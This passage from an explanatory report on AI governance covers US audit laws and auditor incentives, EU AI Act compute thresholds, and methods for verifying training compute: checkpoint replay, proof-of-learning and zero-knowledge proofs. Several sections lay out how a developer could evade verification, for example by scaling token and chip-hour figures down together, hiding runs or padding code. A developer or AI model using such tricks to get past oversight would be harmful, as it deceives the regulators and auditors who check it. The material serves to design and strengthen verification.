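Sources that describe Illinois as the first state to require such audits date from July 2026, before California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law in September. At the national level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could legally break its promise to hire an auditor.

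In July, Mondaq considered federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term, but the Illinois law includes a provision for it. State officials can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A voluntary accord seems unlikely to qualify. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then fails to meet them also breaks the Illinois law.

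### Who audits, and who pays

An Illinois Act requires AI developers to hire auditors who are competent and experienced and have experts in frontier-model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act sets up no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework, but they have yet to build knowledge of frontier models into that work. Specialist laboratories have this knowledge, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research ties to the developers.

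The Act forbids a financial interest, but its list of definitions omits the term, so it is uncertain whether the ban covers a laboratory with a paid research contract. Malackowski and Malackowski, who claim that the Act does forbid such ties, co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new profession. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, was less worried and told CBS News that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work.

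Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition for clients will push even competent auditors to be lenient. He is criticising a plan from Fathom, a non-profit, under which the government would set safety goals and license private bodies to verify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would gain partial protection from lawsuits.

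Scholl compares these verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an employee of one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty for bad ratings was about a decade away and never threatened their survival, whereas a strict agency lost business immediately. Scholl expects AI verifiers to apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and cost. He adds that customers may not object. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection, but a company buying an AI system may accept lenient verification if other people would bear much of the harm.

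Unlike Fathom's plan, the Illinois Act makes audits compulsory. But the developer still chooses the auditor and may pay her directly. The Act bans payments that depend on the result, yet a company that dislikes one year's report can hire someone else the next. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about payment in general, that an auditor may still fear losing future work or access if she criticizes the developer.

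One of their proposed remedies is to accredit auditors. Auditors would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academic researchers help while they train. Accreditation would partly fill the gap in Illinois, but it mainly addresses competence rather than motive, which was the problem with the rating agencies.

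Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would be a non-profit body whose standards need government approval, with power to fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access, which would expose a lenient report within months instead of after a disaster. This addresses Scholl's complaint about late penalties better than licensing alone.

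His doubts about whether governments will impose serious penalties are harder to answer. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000, and that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. AI auditing is an even smaller field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, so an overseer might hesitate to ban even one organisation.

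Changing who chooses and pays the auditor deals with the incentive more directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Even $10 million would comfortably cover an AAL-3 audit at the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate. An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund and set the entry requirements, and assessors would have to move on from each company after a fixed period.

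Scholl considers a similar remedy, assigning verifiers at random, but objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. A fund that chose assessors for their quality could preserve some of that competition, because assessors would compete to satisfy the fund instead of the developer. The fund's money would still come from the industry, so its effectiveness would depend largely on whether the companies could influence its managers.

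Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and large business customers. Insurers are a promising option because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper does not choose between these arrangements because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. It rules out payment by the audited company at AAL-3 and above, so an Illinois audit that the developer pays for directly could not qualify for AAL-3, however thorough it was.

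## Training compute: a notification under the EU AI Act

Alder is too small for the Illinois law but well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. As in Illinois, whether the stricter rules apply depends on the developer's own count. But the EU also requires the developer to report that count to a public authority and explain how it reached the number.

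### When Northmoor must notify

The stricter rules concern models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily tell in advance which models will have such abilities, so Article 51 of the Act supplies a presumption: a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. (A lower figure, 10^23, is the European Commission's rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose at all, which brings lighter duties.)

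Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer usually learns this before the model crosses the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that companies allocate chips before a big training run, so they can estimate the total compute in advance. Northmoor plans to train Alder on 10,000 chips for 100 days, so the two weeks start when it settles that plan, months before Alder exists. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

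In the notification, the developer must give the total to two significant figures, such as 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it estimated the total, including any approximations. That makes the notification a tier 2 claim. The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Alder's true total could therefore be between about 2.4 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a range entirely above the threshold.

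The permitted error matters when an estimate is close to the threshold. If Northmoor had planned a smaller model and estimated 8 × 10^24 operations, a true total of 1.04 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold but still be within the permitted error. The estimate alone would not oblige Northmoor to notify. However, the Commission expects a developer in this position to keep tracking its actual compute use, during training and after release, and to notify if the total reaches 10^25.

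Northmoor may argue in its notification that Alder is not among the most advanced models despite its compute, for example by submitting test results. Northmoor bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on Alder's safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact.

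### Two ways to count

The Commission describes two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Northmoor's 3.5 × 10^25 comes from this formula.

The architecture-based method starts from the structure of the model. For many language models it reduces to

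C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work, so the total is 2 + 4 operations.

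This shortcut assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters of such models. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

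The hardware method can lead to a similar error. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, but chips perform more operations per second at lower precision. According to NVIDIA, its H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones, so an estimate that assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two.

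### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta published the inputs for both methods in 2024, a year before the duty to notify took effect. Models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. The layer sizes in the paper multiply out to about 406 billion parameters, so the first number holds up. The architecture method gives

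6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The paper gives the same figure for the training budget. But Meta may have calculated the budget with this formula, in which case the match shows only that the multiplication is correct.

For the hardware method, the model card from Meta, a fact sheet that accompanies the model, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. Meta measured its performance in a 16-bit format, so the relevant peak is 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed throughout, the chips would have performed

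(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

No large training run keeps its chips at full speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The two methods give the same result if the chips averaged about 35% of full speed.

Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the text passages. At those rates the hardware method gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% to 25% above the architecture estimate and within the Commission's margin. Interruptions may explain the difference. During one 54-day period training stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware trouble, and Meta reported that more than 90% of the time was useful. If the 30.84 million chip-hours include the stoppages, and 90% of the time was useful, then utilization of 38% to 43% while running becomes 34% to 39% overall.

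The shortcut formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. In its example, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations to train this model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives. At that rate, the total rises to 4.1 × 10^25 operations and the average use of the chips to 38%.

Either correction would make the numbers agree, and other corrections may be possible. Meta's card defines its hours as the "total GPU time required for training each model", which may or may not include fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. With this much room for adjustment, the comparison could expose a threefold error but not a 10% one.

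The estimate is much less certain if a developer reports its chip-hours but not what fraction of peak speed the chips reached. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission takes an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours, assumes the chips ran at 50% of peak, and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the other method, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model in the annex. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model of the same size, *UberWeb* estimates only 5.4 × 10^22 operations from 9 trillion tokens. Either the chips in the Commission's example ran far below 50% of peak, or many of the hours were spent on work that the other method doesn't count.

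### Consistent numbers can still be false

Almost all the information specific to Llama's training run comes from Meta. NVIDIA vouches for the chip's speed, and anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but outsiders can't see how many tokens or GPU-hours the training used.

Nothing here suggests that Meta misreported its figures. But suppose a dishonest developer trains an identical model and wants to stay under the EU threshold of 10^25. It divides its token count and chip-hours by four and reports 3.9 trillion tokens and 7.71 million chip-hours. The architecture method now gives 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and the implied use of the chips is still 35%. The comparison would reveal the deception if the developer altered only one number, but not if it altered both in proportion.

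Publishing more detail makes such a lie harder to maintain. If all 16,384 chips in Meta's largest configuration ran throughout the 54-day period, that period alone accounts for 21 million chip-hours, so the liar would have to shorten it too. But extra figures help only if they have a separate origin. Meta's card also gives greenhouse gas emissions of 8,930 tons for this model. For all three models on the card, the emissions work out to 0.41 to 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour if the chips drew their rated 700 watts, so Meta probably calculated the emissions from the chip-hours, in which case they add no evidence.

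### Records that other people hold

An outsider can do better by comparing the developer's figures with records, preferably ones that someone else keeps.

| Record | What it can exclude | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | That the developer used more chip-hours from this supplier than it paid for | Chips that it owned, rented elsewhere or used through a partner; work on a different model |
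| Scheduler logs, which list the jobs that ran on each chip | That the listed jobs ran longer than the developer reported, if nobody has edited the logs | Deleted entries; training under another job name; chips outside the system |
| Electricity records | More computing at the site than the power supply could support | Training at another site; training that the developer passes off as serving customers |

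An auditor would find no cloud bill for the main training run of Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta trained the model on its own clusters. She could instead use chip invoices to estimate an upper limit on Meta's computing capacity. Meta also used its own scheduling software, so the logs would come from the company whose claim she was checking.

Electricity is more promising because the utility can take its own meter readings. At 700 watts per chip, 30.84 million chip-hours use about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. A developer that reported only a quarter of those hours would have to explain where the rest of the power went, but it might be able to attribute that power to other chips at the site. Meta's cluster had 24,000 chips and the main run used up to 16,000 of them. A meter for the whole site can't show what the other 8,000 were doing.

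The timing of power use could therefore be more informative than the total. When a large job starts or stops, thousands of chips change their power use together, and Meta saw sudden swings of tens of megawatts. An auditor with frequent readings from the utility, rather than a monthly bill, could check whether power use dipped during the interruptions recorded in the scheduler log. A match would support the log's record of when the job ran, but it would not show how many operations the job performed.

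A review of these records could raise a compute claim to tier 3. Raising it to tier 4 would require someone to repeat part of the training, which the next section discusses.

### Which operations belong in the total

Even with complete logs, a developer would need a rule for which computing to count. The Commission's general rule is to include all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, and in particular any that directly changed its parameters. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a broader rule that counts all the computing the developer used for the project, with a few exceptions. They warn that developers will otherwise move work into exempt activities.

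The table shows how both rules apply to a smaller model that Northmoor might build. The amounts are invented and are in units of 10^24 operations, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Activity | Amount | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.5 | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.8 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.5 | Count | Count |
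| Training a reward model, which scores answers | 0.2 | Leave out | Count |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | 12.0 | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded runs and experiments | 2.0 | Leave out | Count |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 0.1 | Leave out | Leave out |
| **Total** | | **8.8** | **23.0** |

Northmoor has nothing to notify under the Commission's rule, but its model is at more than twice the threshold under the other. Most of the difference comes from the teacher model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the teacher, and the small model gains abilities that would have cost far more to develop from scratch. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of the stronger model that helped to train it.

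The Commission's exclusion can be defended. A teacher model on the EU market needs its own notification if it exceeds the threshold, and adding its full training compute to that of every student model would count the same compute many times. But this defense doesn't cover a teacher model that the developer never puts on the market.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If it is private, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Developers can therefore lower their totals by publishing synthetic data before using it. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released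 shortly before the project, for instance in the previous six months.

Discarded runs are harder to classify. The Commission does not count experiments whose only benefit was what the engineers learned. But if Northmoor abandons a run and starts the next one from its saved parameters, the abandoned run's compute counts. Casper and colleagues would count abandoned branches whether or not their parameters are reused, because training several versions and choosing the best is part of making the model. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers exclude such branches.

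In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts. The Commission does not discuss the attempts by name, but its general rule and its treatment of private synthetic data both suggest that their compute counts too. The attempts can use more compute than the adjustments. In a related method, Meta typically had Llama generate 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best one for fine-tuning. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. Generating thirty answers of equal length therefore takes about ten times as much compute as training once on the chosen one. A developer that applied the shortcut formula only to its training tokens would leave out all the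 compute used for generation.

Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 is the budget for the main training run only, so it is not the total required under the EU rule. After that run, Meta carried out six rounds of fine-tuning. At each stage it also averaged the parameters of several experimental versions, and the Commission would count the training of every version that went into the average.

Fine-tuning after release can push a model over the threshold. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, as long as the original developer makes the changes. If Northmoor released the model in the table and then used another 1.3 × 10^24 operations to improve it, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^25 and Northmoor would have to notify the Commission. Different rules apply when another company makes the changes.

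Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a reason for each estimate and exemption. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, but the notification itself needs only a total and a description of the method. An itemised report would be more useful because a reader who disagreed with an exemption could add the item back to the total. Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate threshold for cost. If Northmoor bought synthetic data from a supplier, it might not know how many operations the supplier had used to generate it, but an auditor could still check the price.

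### What the Commission can demand

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

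These powers extend to compute figures. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can require any documents and information it needs to check a developer's compliance with its documentation and safety duties. Annex XI to the Act requires developers to document the computing resources used for training. Each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer that reports a false total risks a fine even if nobody audits the figure in advance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. An evaluation could show that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones, but not how many operations were used to train it.

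The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes one set about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, a duty covered in a later section. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

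None of these accounts mentions a check on a compute figure. The Commission may have made one without announcing it, since it keeps the information it obtains confidential. But an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, suggests that the Commission is not yet well equipped to make such checks. In the letter, three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

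In the meantime, the AI Office may be more likely to learn of a false figure from an employee. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an AI Office channel through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can anonymously submit reports in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. An engineer who had worked on a training run missing from Northmoor's total could tell the AI Office which logs to ask for.

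## Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

Bills, logs and meter readings can show that chips were busy, but not that they were training Alder. An auditor could check by training Alder again from the start and comparing the two models, but she would need 10,000 chips for 100 days. She can use far less computing by re-running only parts of the training, because each step depends only on the state left by the previous step and on the next batch of data. If Northmoor saves the training state at regular intervals, she can start from any saved state, re-run a short stretch and see whether she reaches the next one. This method, called replay, can raise a compute claim to tier 4.

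### How replay works

A checkpoint is a saved position in the training run. It contains the model's parameters, also called weights, and whatever else the training program needs to continue. Suppose Northmoor divides Alder's training into 10,000 segments of about 14 minutes each, with a checkpoint at each end of every segment.

1. Before training, Northmoor commits to its code and data by sending the auditor their hashes.
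2. The auditor picks a random number, called a seed. The code uses it to generate Alder's starting weights and to shuffle the data, so Northmoor controls neither.
3. During training, Northmoor stores every checkpoint and sends the auditor its hash.
4. After training, the auditor draws some segments at random.
5. For each one, Northmoor hands over the opening checkpoint and the data. She checks them against the hashes, runs the code, and compares her weights with the closing checkpoint.
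6. She also compares the hash of the last checkpoint with that of the model Northmoor has released.

Replay would catch the dishonest developer from the previous section, who divided both its token count and its chip-hours by four. If the developer submitted every fourth checkpoint and claimed to have trained on only a quarter of the data between them, the auditor's re-run would end well short of the recorded weights.

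In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, in which a developer shows that it did the work of training a model by letting someone re-run the training between saved checkpoints. Shavit (2023) applied this to rules on large training runs. He proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold, for an inspector to compare with the developer's record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then asked how a developer could prove which data it had used.

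Choi and colleagues require a training record to be faithful and unique. A record is faithful if running the declared code on the declared data gives the declared result. It is unique if nobody could feasibly produce such a record without doing the training. Replay tests only faithfulness. Researchers have published ways to forge records that pass early versions of the scheme, so later versions add checks for uniqueness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, extends both requirements to other kinds of computing.

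The random seed is one of these checks. Random starting weights prevent Northmoor from secretly beginning with a model it had already trained, and a random data order defeats any forgery that needs the data in a particular sequence. Another check works because a model tends to memorize text it has just seen. At each checkpoint, the auditor can test whether Alder performs better on the latest batch than on text it has not seen, which takes far less computation than re-running the segment. Baker and colleagues report that Choi's experiments support these defences, but they describe the tests as limited and expect that someone may find new attacks.

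The scheme is poorly suited to reinforcement learning. The model generates its own data during training, so Northmoor can't commit to the data or shuffle it in advance. The auditor would have to check how the model produced each attempt as well as how the developer trained the model on it.

### What a sample of segments costs

If 1% of Alder's 10,000 segments are false, the auditor has a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment in 299 random draws, by the sampling formula from the first section. Re-running those segments repeats about 3% of the training, which takes roughly 30,000 chip-days, or a month on 1,000 chips.

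Re-running segments works much less well when fewer of them are false. The figures in the table apply if she never draws the same segment twice and recognises every false segment she re-runs.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of catching one with 299 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 | 26% |
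| 1 | 3% | 9,500 | 95% |

A single false segment hardly affects the compute claim, since it accounts for only 0.01% of the total, but it could be enough to make the data claim false. If Alder has 405 billion parameters, like the largest Llama 3.1 model, its compute implies about 14 trillion tokens of training text, or 1.4 billion per segment. Northmoor could train on millions of customer messages during one 14-minute segment and leave them out of the record, with a 97% chance that the auditor would not re-run that segment.

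A low chance of detection can still deter a developer if the penalty is large. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on this principle, reasoning that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the cost, exceeds the gain. But a 3% chance of the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is an expected cost of only 0.09% of turnover, which may not deter a company that considers the extra data valuable.

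Running tests that take little compute on every segment helps catch rare falsehoods. For example, if a developer joins the records of two real training runs, the only false segment may be the one at the join, which a random sample will probably miss. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every segment for warning signs, such as an abrupt jump in the weights, and fully re-running only a sample.

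How much training the auditor must repeat also depends on how often Northmoor saves checkpoints. A checkpoint of 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, so 10,001 of them need about 8.1 petabytes, plus space for the extra information required to resume training. If Northmoor saved a tenth as many, each segment would last 2.4 hours, and for the same 95% chance the auditor would have to repeat about a quarter of the training instead of 3%.

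### Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

Even if Northmoor is honest, the auditor's weights may not match the recorded ones exactly. Chips round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

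A graphics chip splits a long addition among many threads that run in parallel, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on which finishes first. Two runs on the same chip, with the same code and data, may therefore differ slightly. A different model of chip, or a cluster of 1,000 chips repeating the work of 10,000, may divide the work differently. The differences can grow during a segment because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

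The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. She can re-run one segment several times, measure how far her own results spread, and accept any closing checkpoint that differs from hers by no more than that. A tolerance that is too wide lets Northmoor hide small changes, while one that is too narrow makes honest segments fail. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails, a check of 299 honest segments has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Baker and colleagues cite some of Choi's training experiments as evidence that hardware variation is small compared with the signs of cheating. This suggests that a workable tolerance exists, but does not establish one for a model of Alder's size.

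A mismatch can have other innocent causes, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in memory or a mistake in the auditor's software. Cankaya worries that the threat of detection won't deter developers if they can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if an inspector treats every bug as a violation. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to a mismatch, first by repeating the segment and then, if the mismatch persists, by requiring fuller disclosure.

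Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) proposed a way to avoid the tolerance by recording rounding decisions. Northmoor and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and then round to the same shorter format. Rounding usually removes small differences between their results, but it can leave a difference when a number is near a rounding boundary. If Northmoor's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. So Northmoor records which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. As long as the underlying differences stay small, the weights match exactly and she can compare hashes. She should follow the record only when her own number is also near the boundary, or Northmoor could use it to alter results. The method slows arithmetic during training and requires a log of the close cases.

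The alternative is to force the chips to add in a fixed order. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. Fixing the order is harder for larger models, because developers often split single layers across several chips, which must then constantly combine their results. The existing settings that fix the order of those additions reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. A developer that controls its own hardware may find this easier. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips.

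### Who gets to see the weights

To replay segments of the training run, the auditor's machines need Northmoor's code, data and weights, which are probably the most valuable things the company owns. Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly guarded computing cluster. The auditor would supply and secure the chips so that she can trust the result. Northmoor would control everything that leaves the building, so that she learns little more than whether the segments match. Cankaya proposes a similar sealed environment, disconnected from outside networks. Important calculations would be repeated on separately sourced machines, because neither side can be sure that the other's chips haven't been tampered with.

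Nobody can buy such a facility ready-made. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from MIRI, rate how feasible the various parts are and how long they would take to design and put in place:

| Part | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed registry of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
| Provably random starting weights | High | Under 1 year |
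| Evidence that a training record is the only feasible one | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Re-running parts of the training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

"Medium" means that some invention is still needed, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. For their time estimates, Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They were also considering rival governments that would spend heavily to cheat. Northmoor and an auditor it hired might both accept a less secure room. Keeping the records and starting from a random seed are the easy parts for the auditor, and Northmoor could begin both before the room is built.

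### Runs that are missing from the record

Replay can only check what Northmoor has declared. Suppose the company rents chips abroad, trains a second model on them, and uses that model to write private training text for Alder. Northmoor then commits to the text along with the rest of Alder's data. Every segment the auditor re-runs will match, yet Northmoor's compute total will be too low under the EU rule, which counts the operations used to generate private synthetic data.

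Baker and colleagues separate the problem into declared and undeclared compute. To verify that a developer or country follows a rule on large-scale AI, an inspector has to establish the four things in the table. The middle column lists some of the methods Baker and colleagues propose, and the last column has an assessment of what replay adds.

| What the inspector must establish | Possible methods | What replay adds |
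|---|---|---|
| The developer did the declared work as described | Replay; records signed by the chips | Direct evidence |
| The declared work followed the rules | Tests of the declared model, data and code | Confidence that she is testing the right things |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Power sensors; devices that copy network traffic | A reliable figure for the declared part |
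| There are no hidden data centres | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | Nothing |

A developer who wants to cheat will choose the row where it is least likely to be caught, so strengthening the first row alone may achieve little. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four rows by itself: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Replay belongs with the sensors, which help to estimate a site's total computing. Replay then confirms how much of that total the declared runs account for.

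In Northmoor's yearly compute accounts, from the section on auditing companies, the auditor had 3.1 × 10^25 operations left over after subtracting Alder's training and the work for customers. Replay can confirm the figure for Alder's training, but it can't show what the remaining operations were used for.

The subtraction is also imprecise, because chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If an inspector accepts repeated work as a general excuse for such gaps, the developer can hide another run in them. A developer might also declare the same job twice and use the second slot for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs and for purposeless calculations in the code.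 They consider code padded with such calculations the hardest of these tricks to counter.

They limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because smaller jobs can fall within the margins of error. That is precise enough to detect another run on the scale of Alder, but not a brief fine-tuning run on customer messages.

People may be a better source of evidence than sensors about the largest hidden projects. By the working paper's count, Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and hiding a run of that size would probably require many people to keep the secret. The methods that rely on people also need no new hardware, whereas engineers have yet to build or test many of the technical methods.

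### Proofs that reveal neither data nor weights

Cryptography offers a way to check the declared work without showing it to anyone. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a standard example, a person has a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend suspects that they are identical. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The person then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the person would have to guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

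To prove that a computation was done correctly, the developer's software translates it into a very large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about whether the equations hold. The result is a short file that anyone can check quickly and that does not reveal those values.

For test results, the proof would show that a model with a given hash produced specific answers to specific questions. If the hash matches the last checkpoint of a verified training record, the auditor also knows how the developer made the tested model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a system called zkLLM that can prove one pass through a model of 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If one pass is enough to check each question and its finished answer, proving the results of Alder's 500-question exam would take up to five days for a model of that size, but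 Alder may be 30 times larger. The proof would not show that Northmoor had reported every attempt at the exam, or that Alder's training data had never included the questions.

Training is much harder because of the number of steps and the kind of arithmetic. Existing systems work with exact whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this for test results but not for training, where the purpose is to prove what the hardware did. They also cite an earlier estimate that proving a whole training run would multiply the work by about 500,000. At that rate, Alder's 100 days would become roughly 137,000 years on the same chips.

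Their own blueprint avoids most of this work by proving samples. It combines the proof with a form of replay that Northmoor carries out itself:

1. Before training, Northmoor publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the data and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the chips hash selected intermediate results. A separate device under the auditor's control hashes the traffic between machines, so that Northmoor can't invent a consistent record of work it never did.
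3. The auditor challenges a random step. Northmoor re-runs it on its own chips and feeds the values into a proving program.
4. The program checks that the values match the earlier hashes, and recalculates a random selection of them. It produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes, and the values remain with Northmoor.

For each large multiplication, the program checks 4,605 randomly chosen results. If 1% of the results were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10^−20. But the auditor still chooses only some steps to challenge, so she would usually miss a single false step here too.

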